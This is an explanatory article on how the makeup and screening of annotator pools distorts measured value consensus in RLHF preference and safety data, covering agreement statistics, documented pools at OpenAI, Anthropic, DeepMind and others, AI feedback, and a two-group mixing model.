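# How the makeup of annotator pools distorts measured value consensus in alignment data

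## What do we measure when we say that annotators agree?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn from large amounts of text. This teaches them to continue a text plausibly, but not necessarily to answer a question well or decline to help with a crime. Developers therefore train them further, partly on the judgments of people who mark which of a model's answers is better, whether an answer is safe, or whether a text is offensive. This further training is a large part of alignment, the work of making a model behave as people want.

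The people who supply these judgments, called annotators, are usually few, and somebody has selected them. When they mostly give the same answers, whether people in general would do the same depends a good deal on who the annotators were. For example, most of the annotators might find a certain joke offensive, or prefer a cautious answer to a frank one, even if most people would not.

### How judgments become a training signal

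The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes three steps. Developers first train the model on example answers that people wrote. Next they collect preference comparisons, in which an annotator picks the better of two responses to a prompt. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a score. Finally, they use the reward model in place of annotators to score the language model's responses, and adjust the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

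Comparisons are popular because picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. Ranking several answers at once also yields many comparisons. In OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

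The usual link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The probability that an annotator prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Training means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

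The formula has no term for the annotator, so it fits one score for everyone. Liu and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming that all annotators have the same underlying preferences. If 70% of the judgments on a pair favor A, the fitted difference in scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A pool in which everyone leans mildly towards A, and would pick it seven times in ten, gives that result, and so does a divided pool in which 70% of people always want A and 30% always want B.

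Some researchers add a reliability parameter for each annotator, which multiplies the difference in scores. All annotators still share one set of scores, so a person with settled but unusual values looks like an unreliable judge. Newer personalized models fit different scores for different people. Direct preference optimization, a common shortcut that skips the separate reward model, keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption. In the lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert similarly complains that helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and the annotator's own culture all end up in a single number, which developers then optimize hard.

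Safety labels are simpler. An annotator marks a conversation or post as safe or unsafe, or as offensive or not, and developers use the labels to train filters or to fine-tune and test models. When several people judge the same item, developers usually keep only the most common answer, called the gold label. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) uses an unusually rich dataset in which 104 annotators judged each of 350 chatbot conversations. Under the usual practice, a 53–51 split on one of those conversations would produce the same gold label as a unanimous verdict.

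Preference data are often reduced in the same way. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets whose makers had published only combined ones. Annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference. Reward models trained on these data favored one response about as decisively when annotators had diverged as when they had agreed. The original release of HelpSteer2 also left out samples with high disagreement, which made the annotators appear to agree more than they did.

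Recording a single winner can also hide the fact that people would accept either answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, without having to choose between them. (Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, for the Federation of Malaya, or 1963, for the formation of Malaysia.) On 85 of 107 prompts, or 79%, at least two of the responses were each accepted by at least two of the three people who judged them. This is weak evidence of consensus, because participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw, and accepting responses at random at that rate would produce the same result on about 80% of prompts. Even so, a format that keeps only one winner cannot record that the runner-up was also acceptable.

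### The pool and the population

The annotator pool is everyone whose judgments enter a dataset. The sampling frame is the list or platform from which the developer can recruit them, such as the registered workers of a crowdsourcing site. The target population is the people whose values the dataset ought to reflect, such as a product's users, a country's citizens or everyone the system affects. Measured consensus is the agreement among the annotators in the pool, while population consensus is the agreement we would find if the whole target population judged the same items.

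Developers can measure consensus within an annotator pool, but they usually want to know about consensus among people beyond it. Agreement within the pool shows that its members answer alike, but not that people outside it would answer the same way, because the data doesn't include their answers.

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, list both majority voting and the choice of annotators among the ways disagreement gets lost. If a dataset's makers release per-annotator labels, meaning each person's judgments before they are combined, readers can recover the disagreement that majority voting removed, but not the views of people who were never in the pool.

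*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) states that collected labels are not a good proxy for the views of the people with a stake in the system, because crowdworkers do not resemble most populations of interest and the average of a handful of annotators can differ greatly from the population's average by chance. It adds that majority voting makes this worse, because the ratings it discards are not a random selection. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) argues that anyone collecting opinions must first decide whom the data should represent, and that capturing the spread of beliefs on each item takes dozens of annotators, if not hundreds.

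Annotators can agree within their own pool even when their ratings barely predict another pool's. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reanalyzes 1,600 machine-written summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately on four qualities. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were clearly responding to something in common. The experts were also consistent with one another. Yet the correlation between the two groups' average ratings was between 0.01 and 0.07 on all four qualities. A language model that scored the same summaries agreed moderately with the experts (0.55 on average) and hardly at all with the crowdworkers (0.04), so a developer could have reported it as a good judge or a useless one, depending on which group they compared it with.

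Summary quality is not a moral value, and the cause of the split is unclear. The experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's first scores before the second, while the crowdworkers rated once and anonymously, so the procedure may explain some of the split. But the example does show that two groups can each be internally consistent and still fail to predict each other's ratings.

### Two ways of scoring agreement

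The simplest score is pairwise agreement, the chance that two annotators drawn from the pool give the same answer on an item. Researchers compute it by finding the share of annotator pairs that match on each item, then averaging over items. The score can look low even when most annotators agree. When three people split two to one, only one of the three possible pairs matches.

The weakness of percent agreement is that some matches happen by accident, and sometimes most of them do. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, gives the example of a search for a rare kind of phrase that covers about 200 of 19,000 words. Two annotators who marked completely different words would still agree on 98% of the text.

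Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement),

where the expected disagreement is what would result if the same answers fell on the items at random. An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. In one of his examples two people, Meg and Owen, each sort ten items into 0 and 1. They match on six, so they disagree on 40%. But 14 of their 20 answers were 0, and shuffling those answers at random would produce about 44% disagreement anyway. Alpha is therefore just 0.095.

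Pairwise agreement can be high even when alpha is about 0. Suppose a large pool labels a set of yes-or-no items, and on every item 90% of annotators choose option 1. Two annotators match if both choose option 1 (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both choose option 2 (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so pairwise agreement is 82% and observed disagreement is 18%. Because 90% of all answers in the dataset are option 1, randomly shuffling the answers across items would also give 18% disagreement. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to disagreement under shuffling, or 1 − 0.18/0.18, which is about 0.

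Now suppose that 90% of annotators choose option 1 on half the items and 10% do on the other half. Each item still has a nine-to-one majority, and pairwise agreement is still 82%. But overall, the answers split evenly between the two options, so chance would produce 50% disagreement, and alpha is 1 − 0.18/0.50, or about 0.64.

The majorities are equally large in both cases, but in the second case the annotators' answers separate one kind of item from another, which raises alpha. Alpha can therefore be low despite broad consensus. If nine in ten annotators find every item in a dataset harmless, alpha will be near zero, although most people would call that agreement.

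Chance agreement matters most for safety labels, where "safe" can be the answer nearly every time. In a preference comparison, the order of the two responses is arbitrary. If developers shuffle it, each position should win about half the time, so chance agreement is near 50%. Ouyang and colleagues report that the InstructGPT annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Assuming 50% chance agreement and ignoring ties, that gives an alpha of roughly 0.45. According to Artstein, computational linguists generally look for 0.8 before they call an annotation process reliable.

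Both scores, including alpha's correction for chance, are calculated only from the pool's answers, so they contain no information about people outside it. Suppose the pool splits 90–10 on every item, with option 1 ahead on half of them, as in the second case above, but the target population would split 60–40 in the same directions. Pairwise agreement would be 82% in the pool and 52% in the population, and alpha would be 0.64 and 0.04, respectively. The majority answers would be the same in both groups, so the gold labels would correctly reflect what most people think, but the agreement scores would badly overstate how many people think it. The size of the gap depends on how large the missing groups are and how much their answers differ from the pool's.

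Changing even a few annotators can change alpha a lot. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), in which annotators looked for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion, reports alphas from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches with the same guidelines. It attributes most of the spread to which annotators worked on which batch. Artstein reports a similar result for a project with five annotators, where alpha was 0.593 for one pair and 0.801 for another. He also notes that resampling the items, the usual way to estimate a margin of error for alpha, cannot capture this variation. A published alpha can therefore have a narrow margin of error even when we have no idea what other annotators would have said.

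Agreement can be computed only for items that more than one person annotated. Krippendorff drops items with a single annotator from the calculation because there is no second answer to compare. Such items are common because the textbook procedure is to have several people judge a sample of the material, check that they agree well enough, and then give each remaining item to one annotator. A published agreement score may therefore describe only a small part of the dataset. If every item has only one annotator, consensus cannot be measured at all.

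### Error, ambiguity and values

Two annotators may give different answers for at least three reasons. One of them may have made a mistake, such as missing a false statement in a fluent response. The item may be ambiguous, so that each answer is sensible under a different reading. Or the two may understand the item in the same way but want different things. Only the last is a disagreement about values, but all three lower pairwise agreement in the same way.

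Zhang and colleagues sorted samples of disagreements from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 by hand, allowing several causes for each. Length was the most common cause, at 38% and 44% respectively. Underspecified prompts contributed to 20% and 22%. For example, when a prompt told the model to pretend to be a database server, one response described itself as a server and the other began to act like one. Errors contributed to 14% and 24%. Annotators also disagreed about when and how a model should refuse a request, which is much closer to a question of values. Most of these disagreements were not mistakes, but many were about taste in formatting and detail, so a low agreement score on general preference data should not be read as a measure of moral division.

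Telling the causes of disagreement apart takes more data than most projects collect. Artstein observes that a slip looks the same as a hard item when there are only two annotators. With more annotators, a lone dissent on a clear case starts to look different from an even split. It also helps to ask the same person again. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) borrows from survey research the idea of a non-attitude, a response from someone who has no real opinion but has to choose. Such responses tend to change when the question is repeated. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. That is a large effect, but removing people also changes who is in the pool, so reduced noise may not explain all of it.

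Asking annotators the same question again can miss differences in how they interpret it. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both can answer consistently from one day to the next. Ghafouri and colleagues stress that such disagreement calls for a better-worded question. Conversely, if a pool's members all read "helpful" the same way because they share a background, they will agree closely, and their agreement will partly reflect that shared reading.

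## Who labels alignment data, and how are they chosen?

The best-documented early annotator pool is the one behind InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, an annotation company. The same contractors produced training data, by writing example answers and ranking the model's responses, and carried out the main evaluations of the finished model.

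OpenAI sent its annotators a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 people answered. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, with one person from each of seven other countries. About 74% were under 35 and about 89% had a university degree.

The nationality percentages are less precise than they look. They fit 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and seven others. If the pool had exactly 40 members, we don't know the nationalities of the other 22, and the American share could be anything from 8% (3 of 40) to 63% (25 of 40). *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) compares several early pools and lists these nationalities as countries of residence. OpenAI had asked about nationality, so a Filipino annotator living in California would be listed as a resident of the Philippines.

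Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and over 96% of them were in English. The annotators therefore had to guess what the writer of each prompt wanted before they could say which response served that person better. Ouyang and colleagues state that the procedure aligns the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)" and not to human values in general.

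### Did screening create the agreement?

OpenAI chose its annotators from a larger group of candidates using four criteria. The first was how well candidates agreed with OpenAI's researchers about which text was sensitive, meaning that it could provoke strong negative feelings. The second was how well they agreed with the researchers when ranking responses by overall quality. The third was their answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. The fourth was the range of topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI asked about this because it wanted a team that could recognize sensitive content across many areas but could not legally hire by demographic group.

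The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement with the researchers on flags and on rankings, and an average grade of 6 for the written answers. The final choice required judgment because self-reported ability has no natural passing mark.

Two of these criteria directly reward candidates for judging as OpenAI's researchers did, and in a third the researchers did the grading. Even so, screening does not seem to have created the agreement in the pool, because unscreened annotators agreed with each other more often. Ouyang and colleagues hired this second group from the same vendors and kept its judgments out of the training data. The unscreened annotators agreed 77.3% of the time (plus or minus 1.3 points), compared with 72.6% (plus or minus 1.5) for the screened ones. The gap of 4.7 points is more than twice the combined margin of about 2 points.

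Annotators who pass a screen requiring 75% agreement with the researchers won't necessarily agree with each other that often. Suppose two annotators each match the researchers on 75% of two-way comparisons, and their disagreements with the researchers are independent. They agree with each other when both match the researchers (0.75 × 0.75) or both disagree with them (0.25 × 0.25), which comes to 62.5% of the time. If they never disagree with the researchers on the same item, they agree with each other only half the time. To reach 72.6% agreement under the independence assumption, each would have to match the researchers about 84% of the time.

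The comparison can't isolate the effect of screening, because OpenAI did not assign people to the two groups at random and the groups may have judged items of different difficulty. OpenAI also changed its instructions, telling annotators to put helpfulness first when producing training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The figures are therefore evidence against the claim that screening explains the pool's high agreement, but they don't show that screening lowers agreement.

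Screening could also have shifted the pool's values without changing the overall agreement rate much. Only about 7% of the prompts in the training comparison data had sensitive content, and about 1% asked for a moral judgment. If screening had raised agreement on the sensitive prompts by 20 points and left the rest alone, overall agreement would have risen by only 1.4 points. For the same reason, the 72.6% agreement rate is very weak evidence about moral consensus, even within the pool.

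Unscreened annotators preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as screened annotators did. This is some evidence that the model had not merely learned preferences peculiar to the people who trained it. But both groups came from the same two vendors, and Ouyang and colleagues call for more work on broader groups of users and on questions where people disagree.

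### A few people can supply most of the data

For the dataset now called HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"), Anthropic recruited US-based workers with a "Masters" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, and later added freelancers from Upwork. It did not filter them by agreement (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Anthropic had also tried international workers and Mechanical Turk's general population, but thought the quality was considerably lower. On the basis of spot checks rather than a systematic study, it excluded everyone outside the United States from the sampling frame.

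The researchers then looked at the roughly 20 most prolific annotators, who had together produced about 80% of the data. They kept those whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied, because they assumed that people who write well also judge responses well. This is a reasonable guess about competence, but it gives no information about whether the annotators' values are typical.

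This concentration reduces the effective size of a pool. If 20 people supply 80% of the judgments in equal parts, each supplies 4%, and two judgments drawn at random come from the same person at least 20 × 0.04² = 3.2% of the time. A pool of about 31 equally busy people would have the same rate. Splitting the remaining 20% of judgments among a thousand occasional contributors would not raise the effective size above about 31, and any inequality among the busiest 20 would lower it.

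A small group also did most of the work in Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), in which people tried to provoke harmful responses from models. About 50 of the 324 US crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. By the measure above, the 324 amount to fewer than 80 equally busy people. A reanalysis that controlled for the most prolific workers did not significantly change the paper's main results, so concentration does not invalidate every finding. But those results concern how models behave under attack. A claim about what people in general find harmful would depend much more on who the 50 were.

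How annotators are paid can affect how much weight each of them gets. Anthropic gave its high-priority tasks to around 30 "select" annotators, about half from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork. In a given week, the Mechanical Turk annotators usually supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons, at least four times as many as the Upwork annotators. Bai and colleagues explain that the Mechanical Turk annotators opted into more work and that payment per task encouraged quick conversations, whereas the Upwork freelancers were paid by the hour.

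Anthropic checked agreement only afterwards, on about 320 comparisons. Its researchers agreed with its annotators about 63% of the time, where coin-flipping would give 50%. OpenAI's 72.6% measures agreement among annotators, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that Anthropic's pool was more divided.

Bai and colleagues also had annotators review one another's conversations. People who more often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because choosing between responses got harder as the conversations became more sophisticated. If Anthropic had dropped annotators with low scores, as many projects do, it would have lost some of these people, and measured consensus would have risen simply because the data had become easier.

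The select annotators also shared a Slack channel with the researchers, who used it daily to give guidance and discuss difficult cases. This is good management and probably makes the data more consistent, but it also means that the annotators' judgments are not fully independent. If the group settles a hard case on Monday, agreement about similar cases on Tuesday partly results from that conversation.

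### What the demographic surveys reveal

Anthropic surveyed its select annotators and a larger group of general workers. Of the 28 select annotators who responded, 19 were White, 20 had a college or graduate degree, and none was 55 or older. Of the 115 general workers who responded, 94 were White and two were 65 or older.

A pool can closely match the population on one category but differ greatly on another. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* reports that 79% of its workers were White, against 75.8% in the US Census estimate, and calls this a slight over-representation. But only one of Anthropic's 115 general workers chose "Hispanic, Latino, or Spanish", a group that makes up nearly a fifth of the US population. The survey recorded one ethnicity per person, so some Hispanic workers may have chosen "White", but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

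DeepMind's annotators for Sparrow, a chatbot trained to follow a set of rules, all lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language, according to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). Of the annotators, 81% were White and 48% were under 35. Google published the demographics of the annotators for its LaMDA chatbot and acknowledged that these annotators might not reflect the chatbot's users. People aged 25 to 34 were over-represented, which *LaMDA* (2022) describes as "to be expected given the sourcing methods".

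These early pools were skewed in different directions. Anthropic's was entirely American and DeepMind's entirely British, while most of the OpenAI annotators who answered its survey were neither. Young adults and people with degrees were common in several pools, but the differences make it risky to assume that alignment data has a single bias, or that a finding about one company's annotators holds for another's.

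### What the public datasets record

Most outside researchers can study only released datasets, such as HH-RLHF. Unlike HH-RLHF, OpenAssistant relied on volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports over 13,500 contributors and 35 languages, but a small number of heavy users supplied a significant share of the material. English dominates because the project grew out of an English-speaking open-source community. Spanish comes next because prominent figures in the Spanish machine-learning community publicized the project. A few well-known people thus shaped the pool more than any sampling plan did.

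The project announced its demographic survey on its Discord chat server and got 270 answers, equal to about 2% of the contributors. Most respondents identified as male. People who follow a project's chat server are probably more committed than the average volunteer, so this result may not hold for the whole pool. Contributors also earned points and places on leaderboards, and a reply earned more if other users ranked it highly. This rewarded people for writing what the community already liked, which affected the range of responses annotators could choose from.

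Kirk and colleagues built PRISM to widen participation, and it links each rating to a detailed profile of the person who gave it. They recruited raters through Prolific, a site that finds participants for research studies. Of about 111,600 fluent English speakers on the site, 68% were in the United States or the United Kingdom, and all the eligible workers in Africa were in South Africa. PRISM's quotas could reduce the weight of the largest countries, but they couldn't add people from countries with no eligible workers, such as Kenya.

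In Community Alignment, a Meta dataset covering five countries, many annotators judge the same prompts. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, matched a subset of 2,215 of the dataset's 3,603 annotators on age, gender and ethnicity. They use the word "representative" only for a separate survey by the polling company YouGov, which also matched people on education and region.

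In arena-style voting, a visitor to a website types a prompt, sees responses from two unnamed models and votes for one. Kirk and colleagues describe the communities that produce this data as narrow and say their prompts lean towards coding and other practical tasks. Visitors decide for themselves whether to take part, so the organizers have no list of people to sample from.

The table below draws on the original papers and on the comparisons by Kirk and colleagues and by Zhang, Milli and colleagues.

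| Dataset | Annotators | Countries | Languages | Annotators per prompt | Demographics disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | Total unclear; about 20 people gave about 80% of the data | United States | English | 1 | Survey totals for 143 people, not linked to judgments |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | Over 13,500 volunteers, including those who only wrote text | Worldwide | 35, mostly English and Spanish | Several, with their rankings merged | Survey totals for 270 people |
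| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 | 38 by residence, 75 by birth | 99% English | 1 | Detailed profile linked to each rating |
| Community Alignment (2026) | 3,603 | United States, France, Italy, Brazil, India | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi; 66% of comparisons not in English | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Age, gender and ethnicity, used to build a matched subset |
| Arena-style voting | Self-selected visitors | Not controlled | Whatever the visitor writes in | Usually 1 | Generally none |

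Even the number of annotators can be hard to establish. In their comparison tables, Zhang, Milli and colleagues list 115 annotators for HH-RLHF, while Kirk and colleagues list 28. Both numbers match groups of survey respondents in the original paper (115 general workers and 28 select ones), but neither counts everyone whose judgments entered the dataset. Anyone who relies on these tables could therefore overestimate or underestimate the number of annotators by a large factor.

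The column for annotators per prompt matters most here. HH-RLHF and PRISM have only one annotator per prompt, so researchers can't measure consensus on individual prompts, although they can still use PRISM's annotator profiles to test whether groups differ on average. OpenAssistant collected several rankings of the same replies, but used a voting rule to merge them into the single ranking it published.

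OpenAssistant and MultiPref had several annotators judge the same prompt before Community Alignment did, although Zhang, Milli and colleagues call Community Alignment the first preference dataset to do so. Earlier datasets rarely released each annotator's judgments, but Community Alignment does.

### The workforce in 2025 and 2026

Much less is public about the annotators behind the commercial models that people use now. Kilcher and colleagues complained in 2023 that human feedback data is expensive to create and often stays proprietary. The disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Google described above cover research projects from 2022, and there is no good reason to assume that those annotator pools resemble the one behind a model released in 2026.

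Community Alignment offers the most recent detailed evidence on how annotators are hired and vetted. Meta hired its annotators through a data-labeling platform, which paid them $28 to $90 an hour depending on their education and country. They completed training and attention tests, and people audited their written explanations for their choices. Anthropic's red-teaming annotators on Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations, or $15 to $19 an hour if they completed two sets, which Anthropic considered the minimum pace. Its Upwork annotators earned $20 an hour, PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour, and OpenAssistant's volunteers were unpaid.

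These amounts come from different years, countries and kinds of work, so they don't establish that pay has risen across the industry. They show that "human feedback" covers very different jobs. Volunteer work attracts AI enthusiasts, and work at $90 an hour may attract people who would never sign up for Mechanical Turk.

Companies also hire specialists such as programmers, doctors and lawyers, often called expert trainers, to write and grade answers in their own fields. A pay scale tied to education is consistent with this practice, but it doesn't show what share of any laboratory's preference data comes from specialists. Their expertise helps them catch errors, such as a dangerous dose that a doctor would recognize and most people wouldn't, but it gives them no special authority on whether a joke is offensive or how frank a chatbot should be about religion. If a company uses the same specialists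 for both kinds of question, its pool will be more highly educated than the public, which may skew the data on values. This is an inference, and no one can check it unless the companies publish more.

OpenAI's survey documents Filipino and Bangladeshi annotators in 2022, and Community Alignment documents annotators in Brazil and India. Commercial pools probably still include many people in lower-income countries, because vendors recruit internationally and labor there costs less. But their share of the pools and the kind of work they do are unknown. Someone who filters violent text affects a model differently from someone who ranks its political answers, even if a company lists both as annotators.

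### When a model does the judging

Human judgments are slow and costly, and Kirk and colleagues note that this gives developers a reason to simulate people with language models instead. In AI feedback, a model picks the better of two responses, and developers train on its choices much as they would on an annotator's.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, guides AI feedback with a list of written principles, called a constitution. A model first criticizes and rewrites its own responses according to these principles, and developers train it on the revisions. A model then compares pairs of responses using the principles, and developers use these comparisons to train the reward model. In the original version, AI comparisons replaced human ones for harmlessness, but people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

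This removes some of the human voting but leaves two groups of people with influence over the outcome. The first group writes the rules, and in the original work it consisted of Anthropic's researchers, a smaller group than any of the annotator pools above. The second group is the people whose judgments taught the judging model what the words in the rules mean. Nearly everyone might accept an instruction to prefer the less offensive response, because each reader can interpret "offensive" in their own way. But the model has to apply one interpretation, which it learned from its training text and earlier human feedback.

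In an experiment by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, the researchers decided which value to favor, such as traditional over secular values, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick whichever of two responses better expressed it. The model did this for thousands of responses. To check its accuracy, the researchers compared its choices with 120 comparisons labeled by hand. It matched the hand labels 86% of the time on the traditional versus secular dimension and 78% on another. Whoever labeled those 120 comparisons therefore set the standard for judging the model's choices.

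An ordinary reward model already depends on a human pool, because it is an automated judge trained on annotators' choices. Bai and colleagues found that their model's scores predicted the annotators' preferences fairly accurately. They added that the predictions should carry over to later users only "if they are well-represented by our crowdworker distribution". An AI judge trained with such a reward model can pass the pool's preferences on to another model, whose developers may never have seen the original annotators' demographics.

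AI judges also make measured consensus harder to interpret. A model may give the same answer a hundred times, which produces a pairwise agreement of 100%, but all of those answers come from one judge. Using several models helps only to the extent that they learned from different people, and outsiders usually can't check this when the training data is secret.

Developers can ask the public to help choose a model's rules instead of judging individual responses. In 2023, Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a constitution. This process included far more people than Anthropic's researchers alone, and voting on a principle takes much less time than judging thousands of conversations. But a vote on principles needs a sampling frame just as a preference dataset does, and this one left out everyone outside the United States.

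## How can the makeup of a pool raise or lower measured agreement?

A population can look more united than it is if the annotator pool leaves out a group, and more divided than it is if the pool includes too many members of a small group. Both effects appear in a simple model with two groups.

### Mixing two groups

Take an item with two options and a large pool made up of groups A and B, which could be younger and older people, or people from two countries. Members of A choose option 1 with probability p, and members of B choose it with probability q. If A's share of the pool is w, then option 1 receives this share of the answers:

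m = wp + (1 − w)q.

Two randomly drawn annotators match if both choose option 1 or both choose option 2, so

pairwise agreement = m² + (1 − m)².

To see what the groups contribute, sort the pairs by membership. Two members of A agree with probability a = p² + (1 − p)², and two members of B agree with probability b = q² + (1 − q)². These are the in-group agreements. A mixed pair agrees with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which works out to the average of a and b, minus (p − q)². Pairs from A make up w² of all pairs, pairs from B make up (1 − w)², and mixed pairs make up 2w(1 − w). Adding them in those proportions gives

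pairwise agreement = wa + (1 − w)b − 2w(1 − w)(p − q)².

Everything before the last minus sign is in-group agreement, weighted by group size. The rest is a mixing penalty, the amount by which agreement falls because the groups answer differently. The penalty is zero if the pool contains only one group or both groups answer alike, and it is largest when the groups are equal in size. Because the gap between p and q is squared, small gaps reduce agreement only slightly. With equal groups, a gap of 10 percentage points lowers agreement by half a point, while a gap of 70 points lowers it by 24.5.

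Suppose p = 0.9 and q = 0.2. Two annotators from A then agree 82% of the time, and two from B agree 68% of the time, but a mixed pair agrees only 26% of the time. The pool's results depend on A's share as follows.

| Share of A in the pool | Answers for option 1 | Pairwise agreement | Three annotators unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 41% | 51.6% | 27% |
| 50% | 55% | 50.5% | 26% |
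| 90% | 83% | 71.8% | 58% |
| 95% | 86.5% | 76.6% | 65% |
| 100% | 90% | 82% | 73% |

If the target population is half A and half B but the pool is 90% A, measured pairwise agreement is about 72%, compared with 50.5% in the population. With two options, agreement in a large group can't go below 50%, so this population is about as divided as it could be. Three annotators from the skewed pool would be unanimous 58% of the time, compared with 26% for three people from the population. If developers shuffle the order of the options, Krippendorff's alpha would be about 0.44 in the pool and 0.01 in the population. The pool's smaller mixing penalty accounts for about 16 points of the 21-point gap in pairwise agreement. The rest comes from the extra weight on A, whose members agree with each other more than B's members do.

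The gold label is still correct in this example, but if the population were only 30% A, most people would choose option 2. The pool would still choose option 1, with 72% agreement. So a dataset can have a high agreement score and still have the wrong majority answer.

No one can detect the problem from the score alone. A pool with no groups, in which everyone has an 83% chance of choosing option 1, would also produce a score of 72%.

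Adding a group can also lower agreement when both groups lean the same way. If group A chooses option 1 in 90% of cases and group B chooses it in 60%, agreement is 77% in a pool that is 90% A and 62.5% in an evenly split one. Most of this drop comes from disagreement within group B. So if agreement falls after a developer broadens a pool, the groups do not necessarily hold opposing views.

### A balanced pool is not a representative one

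Correcting a skewed pool by recruiting the same number of people from each group can produce the opposite error. Suppose the population is 95% A and 5% B, with the same values of p and q. Population consensus is then about 77%, but measured consensus in a pool with equal numbers of each group is 50.5%. Someone who takes the balanced pool's score as the population's would think that a fairly united public was evenly divided.

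Balanced samples are still useful because they include enough members of a small group to learn what it thinks. A representative sample of 200 people from this population would contain only about ten members of B, while a balanced one would contain 100 and so give much better estimates of q and of B's in-group agreement. A researcher who knows the population shares can then put w = 0.95 into the formula and recover the 77%. It is a mistake to report the balanced pool's overall score as though the two groups were equally large in the population.

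"Representative" and "balanced" are easy to confuse. POPQUORN, a 2023 dataset with 45,000 annotations, draws on 1,484 US annotators whose sex, age and race match the shares in the US population. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens correctly describe this sample as representative on those traits, but they also call for a "demographically balanced pool" and describe the sample as balanced. Under the definitions used here, it is representative but not balanced. Each comment in POPQUORN's offensiveness task received 8.7 judgments on average, so a group that makes up 6% of the population would supply about one judgment for every two comments, which is too few to measure agreement within the group on individual comments.

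If groups A and B differ in politics, a pool could have the right shares of sex, age and race and still be 90% A. The choice of items also affects measured agreement. POPQUORN's alpha for offensiveness was 0.29, but Pei and Jurgens had selected many borderline comments, where they expected people's backgrounds to matter most, so the figure is probably a poor estimate of agreement on Reddit comments in general.

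### A test can select for opinions

A screening test can also skew a pool, even when recruitment is balanced. Suppose a developer attracts equal numbers of candidates from A and B, then gives them a test of 20 contested items. The researchers who wrote the test favor option 1 on every item, and a candidate needs at least 15 answers that match theirs to pass. As before, members of A choose option 1 with probability 0.9 and members of B with probability 0.2, independently on each item.

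The number of matching answers follows a binomial distribution. About 99% of candidates from A pass, while fewer than one in five million from B do. The resulting pool is almost entirely from A, and its pairwise agreement is 82%, compared with 50.5% among all candidates, even though nobody has changed their mind or become more careful. Lowering the pass mark to 10 out of 20 would hardly help, because it would admit nearly everyone from A and only about 0.3% of B.

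Real tests usually include many items with a clear right answer, but a few contested ones can still skew a pool. Suppose 16 of the 20 items are so clear that every candidate gets them right, and the other four are contested. With a pass mark of 18, a candidate must match the researchers on at least two of the contested items. Almost all of A still passes, but only 18% of B does. The pool is then 85% A, and its agreement on contested items is 67%. The developer might reasonably consider this a competence test, since 80% of the items do test competence.

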